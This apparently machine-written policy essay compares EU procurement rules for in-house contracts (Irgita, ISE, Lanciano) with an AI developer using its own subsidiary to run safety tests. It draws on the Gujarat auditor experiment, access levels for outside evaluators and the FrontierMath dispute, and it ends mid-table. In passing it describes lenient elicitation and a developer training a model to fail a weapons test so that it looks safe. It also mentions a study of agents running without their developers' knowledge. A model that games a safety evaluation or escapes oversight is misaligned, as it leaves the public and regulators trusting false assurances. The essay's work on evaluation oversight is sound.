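The water company's laboratory is more like an AI developer's safety testers than its pipe repairs are. Article 29 allows the company to hire an affiliated laboratory to test its drinking water without seeking other offers. Drinking-water law governs whether a regulator should trust the results.

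## What procurement law still requires of an exempt contract

A city that passes the three tests in Article 12 can skip the tender, along with the safeguards that make a tender fair. It still has several other duties as a public body spending public money. Few of those duties would bind a private developer that hired its own subsidiary.

### Safeguards that apply only to a tender

If the Barcelona Supercomputing Center's testing company lost its in-house status and had to compete for the €300,000 contract to test an ALIA model, two rules in the EU procurement directive would protect its rivals.

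Article 24 requires authorities to take appropriate measures to prevent, identify and remedy conflicts of interest on the buyer's side. A conflict exists at least when someone who works on the procedure, or could influence its outcome, has a financial, economic or other personal interest that "might be perceived to compromise their impartiality", so nobody has to prove actual bias. If one of the centre's managers were also a paid director of the testing company, the centre would almost certainly have to keep that manager out of the decision, even though the manager's board seat would help the centre pass the control test for an in-house award.

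Article 41 of the European Parliament and Council directive covers bidders that helped prepare the tender. The testing company might have advised the centre on which dangerous capabilities to test for, and so learned the requirements weeks before anyone else. The centre would have to share the relevant information with the other bidders and give them enough time to prepare their offers. The centre could exclude the company only if nothing else would ensure equal treatment, and only after giving it a chance to show that its involvement could not distort competition. The centre would also have to record the steps it took.

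An in-house award involves no competing bidders, so neither rule applies. The rules' absence does little harm to fairness between bidders. Even if they applied, they would do little to protect people who rely on the test results, because an official with no stake in any bidder could still prefer the most lenient tester.

### Kaunas and its two mowing contracts

In March 2014, after a tender, the Lithuanian city of Kaunas hired a private firm, Irgita, to mow and cut its green spaces for three years. The contract set a maximum quantity of work but no minimum. In May 2016, with ten months left on that contract, the city gave essentially the same work to Kauno švara for five years. Kaunas owned all of Kauno švara, which earned 90.07% of its turnover from work for the city. The award clearly met the exemption's three tests, but Irgita sued, and an appeal court annulled it. Lithuania's Supreme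 Court then asked the Court of Justice for guidance.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 3 October 2019* (2019), known as *Irgita*, that member states may add their own conditions. Article 12 allows states to leave in-house contracts outside the directive but does not oblige them to permit such contracts. Since 2017, Lithuania has allowed them only in exceptional cases, when a tender could not ensure that a service was continuous, of good quality and available. This is close to the competition test that FEAD wants for the whole EU. Finland's minimum shareholding is another national condition. A state must set out such conditions clearly enough for authorities and companies to predict how they will apply.

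The Court also held that an in-house award that meets Article 12 "is not as such compatible with EU law". Its reasoning shows that it meant such an award is not automatically compatible. An authority must still respect the principles of equal treatment, non-discrimination, mutual recognition, proportionality and transparency. The Lithuanian judges therefore had to consider whether Kaunas had broken its contract with Irgita, had described its needs too vaguely by guaranteeing no minimum volume, or had in effect rewritten the first contract by awarding the second.

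### Italy's duty to give reasons

Four months later, the Court applied the first part of *Irgita* to Italy. Lanciano and two other municipalities in Abruzzo had, without a tender, given their waste and street-cleaning services to Ecolan, a company owned by 53 public bodies. Rieco, a private competitor, argued that Lanciano had never properly assessed whether an in-house award was justified.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Ordinanza della Corte di Giustizia dell'Unione Europea* (2020) sets out the Italian rules. Under the 2016 procurement code, an authority that wanted to buy a service in-house when it was available on a competitive market had to do three things:

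- assess whether the in-house company's offer was economically reasonable, given the nature and value of the service
- explain why it was not using the market
- explain how the community would benefit, including in terms of universal access, social aims, efficiency, cost, quality and the best use of public money

For local public services of economic importance, a separate law required the authority to publish a report on its website giving the reasons for the choice and showing that the award met the EU conditions. The report also had to define the provider's public service obligations and state any compensation for them.

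Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, read the code as allowing an in-house award only if the market had failed and the authority's own company would make up for that failure. It thought Lanciano had not given adequate reasons, but it also doubted that EU law allowed Italy to be so strict. In its view, deciding whether to do the work in-house comes before any decision to outsource, since an authority needs the market only when its own resources are not enough. The Court of Justice saw no conflict. De Bandt's *National legislation may limit the use of in-house transactions* explains that the Court extended *Irgita* to companies that several authorities control together, because joint control is the only difference between the two forms of the exemption.

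Italy has since replaced the 2016 code, but the rule shows what a duty to justify in-house testing could look like. A public developer might argue that using its own company was more secure because fewer outsiders would handle an unreleased model. It would find it harder to argue that the public benefited from its own company judging the model, and it would have to make that argument where evaluators and journalists could read it.

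### How much Irgita changed

Lawyers disagree about the second part of *Irgita*. *In-house procurement may not be compatible with EU law*, on the Polish legal site In Principle, treats the duty to respect the treaty principles as one that authorities already had. Janssen and Olsson (2019), in *The public cooperation-saga continues in Irgita*, thought the judgment might change a great deal but were unsure whether the judges had meant it to.

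Part of the uncertainty comes from the Court's remark that exempt cooperation between public bodies must not distort competition with private companies. The Court was citing a recital of the directive but left out the end of the sentence, which limits the concern to cooperation that gives one private provider an advantage over its competitors. Read with that ending, the remark may only repeat the reason for the ban on private shareholders. But Kaunas owned all of Kauno švara, so the judges had no obvious reason to mention that ban. If they instead meant that authorities must weigh every effect on the market, the exemption might become unusable because, as Janssen and Olsson point out, every in-house contract takes some work away from private firms.

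The other uncertainty is when the treaty principles apply. If they apply to every in-house award, an authority that has passed the Article 12 tests could still fail a second one. Janssen and Olsson object that the procurement directives are themselves a detailed version of the treaty's free-movement rules, and that in *Parking Brixen* the Court applied the in-house exemption under those rules too. They prefer to limit the second test to cases like Kaunas, where an in-house contract takes work from a contract that the authority has already put out to tender.

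They also consider the milder possibility that transparency only requires an authority to announce that it is using the exemption, but they think it unlikely that the Court meant this. The publication duty in the Commission's leaked draft would put a similar requirement into legislation.

Hartung, in *In-House Procurement*, considers that the *Irgita* judgment left open how the in-house exemption relates to competition law. The Jelgava ruling has since settled part of that question for the EU ban on abuse of dominance, but *Irgita* depended partly on Lithuania's own competition law, which goes further than the EU ban. A later article, *Life after Irgita (C-285/18)*, still finds the choice between internal and external resources uncertain.

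### Berlin's free software for Cologne

A May 2020 judgment suggests that the principles apply more widely than Janssen and Olsson hoped. Berlin's fire brigade manages its operations with software called IGNIS Plus, which the city had bought from Sopra Steria. In 2017, Berlin gave the software to Cologne free of charge, and the two cities agreed to share any modules they added later. ISE, which sells competing software, complained that there should have been a tender.

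In *Informatikgesellschaft für Software-Entwicklung (ISE) mbH v Stadt Köln* (2020), the Court of Justice of the European Union doubted that the software was really free, because it would need constant updating and each city would benefit from what the other paid for. The arrangement was therefore probably a public contract. It could still be exempt under Article 12(4), which covers cooperation between authorities when neither controls the other, but such cooperation must not give a private company an advantage over its competitors. Article 12(4) does not mention this condition, an omission the Court called regrettable but not decisive.

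The private company was Sopra Steria, which was not a party to the agreement between the cities. According to ISE, the main expense was adapting the software, for which Cologne had estimated €2 million and Berlin had announced a €3.5 million project. Maintenance cost another €100,000 a year. If only Sopra Steria could do this work, giving Cologne the software would bring Berlin's supplier a new customer without competition.

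The Court therefore told the German judges to check whether both cities had the source code, whether they would give it to bidders for later work, and whether the code alone was enough for those bidders to compete on equal terms. *Cologne professional fire department may continue to use operations control software*, by Heuking Kühn Lüer Wojtek, the law firm that represented Cologne, reports that the court in Düsseldorf finally allowed the cooperation to continue.

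The judgment in *ISE* bears on both parts of the dispute over *Irgita*. The Court held that even exempt cooperation remains a public contract, so the directive's general principles in Article 18, such as equal treatment and transparency, still apply. It held this even though Cologne, unlike Kaunas, had not taken work away from an earlier tendered contract. *ISE* did not concern an in-house company, but its reasoning probably applies to one, because the in-house exemption also covers "a public contract" and places it outside the directive in the same words. On competition, however, the Court considered only whether a private company gained an advantage, which supports the narrower reading of its remark in *Irgita*.

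Sanchez-Graells argues in *Public procurement and [AI] source code transparency, a (downstream) competition issue* (2022) that the three checks should apply whenever an authority buys software, including AI. Authorities would then always need the right to pass the source code on to later bidders, although the model contract clauses being drafted for the Commission at the time made access to the code optional. The judgment gives his argument some support because it requires, in general terms, an authority tendering work on software it has bought to give bidders adequate information. For AI, the code may not be enough, since a rival might also need the model's trained parameters or data.

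Public developers could face the same problem with testing tools. Suppose another public institute gave the Barcelona centre a set of cyberattack tests that a private evaluator had written, and only that evaluator could adapt them to each new model. The centre would get the tests for free but depend on that evaluator for years.

### The in-house company's own purchases and pay

An in-house company usually has to hold tenders when it buys from outsiders. Otherwise, a city could avoid procurement law by giving a contract to its own company, which could then hire any private firm it liked. According to the lawyer Deividas Soloveičik, this happened in Lithuania, where authorities used subsidiaries that bought on the market like private businesses. The practice became a national scandal, and Lithuania responded with its strict rules of 2017.

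EU law closes most of this gap by treating many such companies as contracting authorities themselves. In *LitSpecMet* (C-567/15, 2017), the Court held that a repair company wholly owned by Lithuania's state railway was a contracting authority if the railway needed the company's services for its public-interest work and the company could be guided by considerations other than profit. This applied even though the company also worked for outsiders. Italy directly required in-house companies to buy works, goods and services under the procurement code.

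The exemption therefore often postpones competition instead of removing it. If the Barcelona centre's testing company hired outside chemists to test for weapons risks, it would normally have to open a large enough contract to competing bids. T is a private company, so it could hire a firm owned by one of D's investors without seeking other bids.

The price a city pays its own company is subject to State aid law, which restricts public support that favours particular businesses and distorts competition. Article 1(4) of the directive expressly leaves these rules in place. They matter most when an in-house company also sells on the market.

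Under the Court's 2003 *Altmark* judgment, compensation for a public service is not State aid if it meets four conditions. One is that, if the provider was chosen without a tender, the payment must be based on the costs a typical, well-run company would have in doing the job, plus a reasonable profit.

If a public owner overpaid its company so that the company would pass the activity test, as D could do with T, a competitor could therefore complain that the extra money was unlawful State aid. State aid law does not apply to D's payments to T because they are private money.

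### What a private developer would have to match

If D borrowed only the exemption, it would gain a city's freedom without the accountability that goes with it.

| Duty | Does it apply to an in-house award? | Counterpart when D hires T |
|---|---|---|
| Keep staff with a personal interest out of the decision (Article 24) | No | Company law on directors' conflicts, which mainly protects D and its shareholders |
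| Offset the head start of a bidder that helped prepare the tender (Article 41) | No | None |
| Justify using one's own company | In some countries | Partial: signatories of the Code must justify using no external evaluator, but not choosing T for internal tests |
| Respect equal treatment and transparency | Yes, though lawyers dispute how far | None, unless D is dominant |
| Avoid giving a private supplier an advantage | Probably, after *ISE* | None, unless D is dominant |
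| Make the in-house company tender its own purchases | Usually | None |
| Avoid overpaying the company | Yes, if the payment could be State aid | None in procurement or State aid law, though tax rules may limit prices within a group |

D could voluntarily take on some of these duties by publishing why it chose T over outside evaluators, how much it pays T, and which firms T hires. A rival evaluator could then challenge D's claim that nobody else was able to do the work, and customers could see if T's budget fell just before a major release. But publishing these facts would not prevent biased test results.

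## Conflicts of interest when a developer's own company tests its models

Tendering rules protect the suppliers that want a contract and the public money that pays for it, while independent testing protects people outside the contract who rely on the result, such as a hospital's patients when criminals use D's model to help attack its network. D could follow every procurement rule when hiring a tester without making those patients any safer.

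A bad safety test is also harder to notice than bad fuel or a leaking pipe. If T tests too gently, D gets a clean report that looks just like an honest one, and the mistake may stay hidden until someone misuses the model.

D does have reasons to want accurate test results. A dangerous model could lead to lawsuits, fines and lost customers, and a problem is cheaper to fix if T finds it early. The conflict is probably mildest during development, when results stay inside the company. It is worst just before a launch, when a bad result could delay sales and outsiders will want to know what T found.

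### Where D's interest can enter T's work

A developer's interests can affect its testing company's results even if nobody falsifies them, because the company chooses which tests to run. Soder and Oueslati (2025) point out in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* that testers of general-purpose models have great discretion over their methods, which leaves room for bias. For example, if the company measures hacking ability with short puzzles, the developer's model may look harmless, although a week-long attack on a practice network would have shown otherwise.

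T must also try hard enough to find dangerous abilities, which often show up only after a tester has found the right prompts, connected the model to suitable tools or given it extra training. Evaluators call this work elicitation. A tester who stops after two days can truthfully report finding nothing. This may be the easiest way for testing to become lenient, because readers of the report can hardly tell how hard T tried.

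Then someone has to decide which results are bad enough to matter. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, observes that developers' safety policies often set very high thresholds for unacceptable risk and make vague claims about safeguards. That leaves plenty of room to argue over a borderline score. The developer may judge the results even when outsiders run the tests. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind let the outside testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro choose their methods, but its own experts rated how severe the results were and wrote the reports.

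D also decides when T gets the model. If a bad result comes three months before launch, D does more safety training, but if it comes three days before, D and T end up arguing about it. Even a test that ends before launch can come late, because D's own staff may already be using the model. OpenAI's outside testers finished their work on GPT-5 only after the company had deployed it widely among its own staff.

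After the tests, the developer controls what the public reads about them. It could publish a summary that is accurate in every sentence but leaves out the worst transcript.

Testers can also have a personal financial interest, such as shares in D or the hope of a bonus if the launch goes well. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in a company they audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. They do not propose a complete ban because many experts in the field hold such shares, and excluding them all could leave too few qualified people. Former employees of privately held AI companies often cannot sell their shares quickly.

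Finally, an outside evaluator that reports unfavourable results might not get more work from D. T has more to lose, because D provides most of its revenue and could close it.

### The Gujarat experiment

No published study appears to have compared affiliated and independent testers on the same AI model. The best evidence that changing who selects and pays a tester can change the result comes from a two-year experiment with factories in Gujarat, India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

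From 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat required plants with high pollution potential to hire a certified auditor each year. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its certificate.

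But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, although the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000. For 24,000 rupees, many auditors presumably did not take all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers left 240 of them under the old system and changed four things for the other 233, whose auditors worked as follows:

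- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the backchecks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

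Towards the end of the second year, the researchers also backchecked some plants under the old system, without telling the auditors beforehand. For dust from boiler chimneys, auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, and 73% as just within it, at 75% to 100% of the limit. The backchecks found 59% of the plants over the limit and only 19% in that narrow band. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

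The new system made such false reports about 80% less likely and cut auditors' understatement of pollution by nearly 70%. But auditors still reported 39% of dust readings as just under the limit, compared with 14% in the backchecks.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, including 15 of the 34 firms active in the second year. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal when they worked under the new rules. The improvement therefore cannot have come from better firms joining the new scheme.

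Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits, mainly because the dirtiest plants had cut their water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The average effect also depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

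The experiment tested all four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much random assignment or central payment would achieve alone. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this change had a separate effect. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on one another. A plant that can still choose its auditor will look for a lenient one even if a central fund pays, and without backchecks a plant could secretly pay an assigned auditor.

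Some differences make the lesson weaker for AI. Many of Gujarat's auditors seem to have invented numbers, which is cruder than the quiet leniency one might fear from T. A second laboratory can remeasure the dust in a chimney, but the result of a dangerous-capability test depends heavily on the tester's effort. Gujarat's regulator also punished polluters, so an honest report had consequences. In the year before the study, about a tenth of the plants had their water or electricity cut off at least once.

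The auditors who distorted their reports worked for separate firms that could find other clients, and the plants did not own those firms. T depends on D much more than those firms depended on any one plant, so the lesson applies even more strongly to T.

### Evidence from credit ratings

A credit rating is more like a safety evaluation than a pollution reading is, because it is a judgement about what might go wrong. Duflo and colleagues summarise a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

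Comparing ratings of the same company rules out the possibility that one agency had safer clients. But nobody assigned the payment models at random, and the agencies may have differed in their methods, staff or access to company information. The fact that the gap grows with the business at stake is therefore more informative than the gap itself, since a fixed difference in method would not normally produce that growth. Investors can also check rating agencies against a long record of defaults across many clients, whereas AI evaluators have few clients and almost no record of catastrophes.

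In another 2011 study, Griffin and Tang compared two teams within a single rating agency, which makes the study relevant to a developer's own testers. The agency's surveillance team judged collateralised debt obligations, the bundles of loans that became notorious in the 2008 financial crisis, more accurately than the team with closer ties to the business side. The difference between the teams predicted later downgrades. Employees of the same company can apparently reach different conclusions depending on how closely they work with the business side. This gives some support to laws that separate testers from the rest of a company, though the evidence comes from one agency and one kind of product.

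### What T can do that outsiders often cannot

The case for in-house testing is stronger than these studies suggest, because even an honest tester will miss problems if it cannot examine the model properly.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reviews public reports on the access that outside evaluators get. Most have "black-box" access, which means they can send prompts and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning. They often receive little technical information, some of which they cannot verify, and have days rather than weeks for the work. For example, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

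Such limits matter most for elicitation. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new tests or repeat failed ones, so they mainly find obvious problems. Custom training can draw out abilities that prompting misses. Testing with full "white-box" access, which includes the model's internal activity, has revealed harmful behaviour in openly available models, but Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried this on a closed one.

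T could have all of this from the first day. It could test versions of the model throughout training, ask the engineers why a result looked odd and run the test again the next morning.

Security is another argument for T. An outsider who can see the probabilities behind a model's answers may be able to work out details of the model's design, and an outsider who works for several developers could carry know-how between them. Attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

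Expertise is scarce outside the developers. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialised evaluators and government institutes together employed only a few hundred people full-time on the safety of the most advanced models. They estimated that Apollo Research had roughly 15 to 20 staff and METR had 21 to 50. If D employs many of the best people in the field, T will probably be more skilled than most outside testers D could hire.

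Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, accept that internal reviewers have inside knowledge, but argue that commercial priorities and organisational bias often constrain them. Outsiders also bring different methods and may notice things the developer's staff no longer see. OpenAI itself says outside assessors protect it against "self-confirmation".

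Most of the in-house testing company's advantages come from the access the developer gives it, and the developer could give an outside tester much more access. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access so that developers, evaluators and regulators can at least use the same terms.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and answers, including from versions with fewer safeguards | System prompt, outline of training data, details of safeguards, statements about internal results | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
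| AL2 | Also custom training and the probabilities behind each answer | Also detailed descriptions of internal test methods | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in ability |
| AL3 | Also the model's internal activity | Also full internal reports and a detailed breakdown of training data | More than 20 business days | Models whose release depends on the results |

They read the first level as the minimum under the Code of Practice and consider the second "clearly within reach" for developers today. They argue that secure connections, confidentiality agreements and on-site rooms could reduce the risk of leaks, as in other industries. They concede that the Code is open to interpretation and that they saw only public information. For instance, they found no developer that had given evaluators more than 20 business days, but xAI told the Future of Life Institute that one of its testers had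 more than five weeks.

Until outside testers get better access, D will often be choosing between a deep test by a dependent company and a shallow test by an independent one. An outsider with five days and little more than a chat window might miss something that T would find in a month. D therefore has good reason to use both, as the Code generally requires.

### Outside testers have conflicts too

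Developers do not own METR, Apollo Research or Irregular (a commercial testing company formerly called Pattern Labs). All three tested GPT-5, but their funding comes from very different sources.

| | Main funding | Money from developers | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Donations | Accepts none, but uses free model access | No company veto over its 2026 industry report, but companies could withhold their information |
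| Apollo Research | Includes fees for evaluations | Generally asks for market rates | Depends partly on the developer's terms |
| Irregular | Venture capital and customers | Developers are among its customers | No general terms appear to be public |

METR has the strictest funding rules of the three. It accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, earlier described a looser rule that let employees donate if they were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of METR's funding. METR still accepts a great deal of free model use from developers, which would be expensive to replace. It also earns a small part of its income by advising the AI Office on how to assess loss-of-control risks.

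Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) takes the opposite view on fees, arguing that evaluators deserve fair pay, as in established industries. Apollo Research's policy rules out fees that depend on the result, as well as grants or investments from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Anyone with a financial interest in a developer must stay out of that developer's evaluation. These rules deal with the crudest conflicts, but they cannot remove the hope of being hired again. Apollo Research describes its fees as suitable only until better arrangements exist.

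Irregular has investors who expect a return. In 2025 it announced $80 million of funding from backers including Sequoia Capital, which has also invested in OpenAI. An investor with stakes in both a developer and its tester might tolerate lenient testing, though no public evidence suggests that this has happened.

The right to publish varies by developer as well as by evaluator. In late 2025, Anthropic let outside evaluators publish after a review in which it could redact material. OpenAI required approval for anything based on confidential testing before release, and had the final say over what its own safety report included.

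METR got better terms in early 2026, when it studied whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without their developers' knowledge. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that none of the four companies had the right to approve the final text. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor changes in response. But any company could have left the project before approving the use of its confidential information, without the public hearing about it. The companies could also redact that information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions.

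METR says it set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions because its work depends on good relationships with developers. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It stands by its conclusions, and leaving out weak claims may simply be good editing. But METR felt some pressure to stay on good terms with developers, even though it takes no money from them, because it needed their models and information.

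### The FrontierMath dispute

Undisclosed funding caused an earlier dispute. In November 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems that it kept secret so that developers could not train their models on the answers. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of them, while no earlier model had solved more than 2%. The same day, Epoch disclosed in an updated version of its paper that OpenAI had supported the project.

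OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems from Epoch, owned them and could see the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch was holding back. According to Epoch, OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems said they had not known about OpenAI's involvement. In January 2025, Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, admitted that the organisation should have been more open and said that its contract had prevented earlier disclosure.

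Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke that verbal promise. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025, but both the model and the set of problems had changed since December. Outsiders could not check a verbal promise, so they could not tell a real advance from an advantage that OpenAI had paid for.

Epoch AI's *Funders* page now lists a March 2025 grant of $70,000 for FrontierMath from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. FrontierMath measures mathematical skill, so a flattering score endangered nobody directly. If a test measured whether a model could help make biological weapons, a developer that had seen the questions could train its model to fail them and so appear safe.

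### Why a tender would not cure the conflict

Procurement law usually addresses favouritism by letting suppliers compete. Gujarat's plants already had a competitive market for audits, with 42 firms active in the first year of the experiment. Those firms competed on price and, it seems, on leniency. Because the plants wanted reports showing compliance and had little use for accuracy, competition drove the price of an audit below the cost of doing the work.

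A tender run by D could have the same result. D might publish fair criteria, treat every bidder equally and still choose the evaluator with the least demanding methods, perhaps because its offer was also the cheapest and quickest. Competition helps only if the buyer wants a good test, or if someone else sets the standard and checks the work.

### Changing who selects and pays

A regulator could assign evaluators to developers, as the researchers in Gujarat assigned auditors to industrial plants. Developers could then no longer choose a lenient tester, and evaluators would have less reason to fear losing a developer's next contract. The AI Office can already appoint its own experts to evaluate a model, but developers still choose the external evaluators for their assessments before release.

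Having a regulator assign testers would have drawbacks. Random assignment worked in Gujarat because one certified auditor could measure dust about as well as another, but an expert in testing models for deception cannot take over a test for biological weapons, so the regulator would have to draw from a short list for each risk. The regulator might also have interests of its own, for example if its government wanted a national AI company to succeed.

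Developers could also pay into a common fund instead of paying evaluators directly. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a basic outside audit costs between $300,000 and $600,000. If 15 developers each released four models a year that needed an audit, the total at the upper end of that range would be $36 million a year, a small amount for companies that spend billions on computing power.

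Brundage and colleagues also consider payment by insurers, which lose money if they misjudge a risk, and by businesses that use AI in high-stakes or regulated sectors. They do not recommend a particular model because there is so little evidence, but they wanted progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026. Insurers' incentives seem best suited to ordinary accidents, because an insurer whose policy pays at most $100 million has little financial reason to care whether a disaster would cost $1 billion or $100 billion.

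A common fund would not have solved METR's problem, which was access. To get access without relying on a developer's goodwill, evaluators would need a right to examine models. That right would have to specify how early they could start, or D could still hand over the model a few days before launch.

Rotation looks like the weakest of the usual remedies. Gujarat made plants change auditors after three years, but the auditors still misreported because each new firm had the same reason to please the plant. In the United States, three former heads of the securities regulator supported mandatory rotation for company auditors after the scandals of the early 2000s, but Congress did not adopt it. With so few AI evaluators, a strict rule could also force a developer to replace a team that had just learned how its models worked. Occasional changes could still be worthwhile, since a new team might spot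 something the previous one had missed.

A right to publish would stop D from suppressing an unfavorable report. It would need an exception for details that could help an attacker, and someone other than D should decide which details the exception covers. But the right would not help if T never ran the relevant test, and an evaluator that needs D's cooperation next year may choose not to publish.

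### Assurance levels and backchecks for T

Brundage and colleagues would make outside auditors state how much confidence their conclusions deserve. They propose four AI Assurance Levels.

At the first level, auditors spend a few weeks to a few months on one system and largely take the developer's word for what they cannot see. They might report finding no evidence that the model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At the second, they spend at least several months examining the company as well as its models, read internal records, interview staff and repeat some of the developer's own tests. At the third, auditors stay for years and can examine almost anything, and someone other than the developer must pay them. At the fourth, auditors should be able to detect even deliberate deception by checking the computer hardware and carrying out inspections at short notice.

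The paper recommends the first level for all developers of the most advanced models and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. It said in January 2026 that the third and fourth levels might become possible in 2027 if investment began soon. An outside audit at the second level might cost $1 million or more, and a year of auditing at the higher levels might cost several million.

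The levels would help readers notice when a clean report was based on little effort, and would make it harder for D to present a two-week test as proof that its model was safe. T's own reports would not qualify for any level, however thorough, because Brundage and colleagues do not consider a company's internal auditors independent enough to provide credible assurance by themselves.

The developer's own testing company could still do most of the testing, with outside auditors repeating a sample of its evaluations, much as engineering colleges repeated auditors' pollution readings in Gujarat. If a regulator chose the auditors and they picked a random fifth of the tests, the company would not know which results they would check. This might work better than in Gujarat, because pollution changes from day to day, while the developer can keep an exact copy of the model the company tested.

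Repeating T's tests would expose invented or selectively reported results but not a badly chosen set of tests, and repeating a half-hearted attempt at elicitation would produce the same reassuring result. The auditors would therefore also need time to run their own tests and the freedom to try harder than T did.

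## Laws that let a company's own unit do official testing

Product-safety law lets some manufacturers use their own testers for legally required checks, but they must show that the testers work apart from the people who design, make and sell the product. Procurement law has no such condition, and instead requires a city that wants to use its own company to show that it controls that company.

### Accredited in-house bodies

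Before a manufacturer can sell a lift or a toy in the EU, it must show that the product meets the legal safety requirements. Most of these product laws follow a template, *Decision No 768/2008/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008). Its recitals describe the manufacturer as "best placed" to carry out the assessment because it knows the design and production process in detail. For riskier products, the law can involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a state has designated to check products against EU law.

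For some checks, the manufacturer can use an accredited in-house body instead. Article R21 of the template sets four conditions:

- A national accreditation body must have accredited it.
- It must be a separate and identifiable part of the company, with reporting lines that ensure its impartiality and demonstrate it to the accreditor.
- Neither the body nor its staff may be responsible for designing, making, supplying, installing, operating or maintaining the products they assess. They may not do anything else that could compromise their judgement.
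- It may work only for the company it belongs to.

In accreditation, an outside body examines the testers, who test the products. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026), written by staff of Germany's accreditation body, describes the process. Each EU country has a single accreditor, a non-profit public authority that assesses testing organisations against international standards and continues to monitor them.

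The template gives legislators a set of assessment procedures, called modules, to choose from, and in-house bodies may act in only four of them. Module A1, as Lexaris reproduces it, requires tests of one or more specific aspects of every item produced, and the manufacturer chooses whether its in-house body or a notified body does them. Module A2 replaces these tests with product checks at random intervals. Modules C1 and C2 involve the same kinds of check, but only after a notified body has approved the design.

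An in-house body therefore checks finished products but never approves a new design. For AI, checking products is less useful than approving designs, because every copy of D's model is identical. D needs T to judge whether a new model is dangerous, which is much closer to approving a design.

### User inspectorates

Chemical plants and refineries contain large numbers of boilers, pipes and pressure vessels. The European Union's Pressure Equipment Directive (2014/68/EU) allows member states to let a company's own inspectors, known as a user inspectorate, approve such equipment in place of a notified body.

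A user inspectorate can do more than an accredited in-house body. Under Module G it can assess an individually built vessel, including its design, even in the most hazardous of the directive's four categories. In return, the vessel may not carry the CE marking, the sign that a product meets EU requirements, and only plants that the inspectorate's own group operates may use it. The whole group must follow a common safety policy, and the inspectorate may work only for the group. The member state must tell the Commission and the other states which inspectorates it has authorised and which plants they cover.

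Article 25, which the UK's legislation website reproduces in *Notification of Conformity Assessment Bodies*, also sets more detailed conditions for impartiality than Article R21. An inspectorate must have its own legal personality and reporting lines that show its impartiality. Its managers and inspectors may not be directly involved in designing, making, marketing, using or maintaining the equipment. They must be free from pressure, particularly financial pressure, and their pay may not depend on the number or results of their assessments. Article R21 has no such rule on pay, although the template imposes one on notified bodies.

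The restriction to the group's own plants probably explains why the directive gives these inspectors so much authority. If they pass a weak vessel, any explosion will happen in their employer's own plant. The company cannot sell the vessel to a customer, though workers and neighbours may still get hurt.

By analogy, T might clear models that D uses only internally, for example to write D's own software, while an independent body would examine any model that D wanted to sell. But a pressure vessel stays where the company installs it, whereas a thief could copy a model over the internet. A model with enough access to other systems could also do harm outside D while still running on D's computers.

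### The AI Act's two routes

The AI Act adopted self-assessment by manufacturers and the use of notified bodies from this tradition, but it did not create an accredited in-house body. Its assessment rules cover "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those for certain sensitive uses and those that serve as safety components in certain regulated products. The rules do not cover D's general-purpose model as such, which falls under separate duties spelled out in the Code of Practice, but they would apply if D built a high-risk system on that model, such as a tool that ranks job applicants.

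The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out who assesses what. This depends largely on harmonised standards, which are European technical standards a provider can follow to show that it meets the law.

| High-risk AI system | Who assesses it | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|---|
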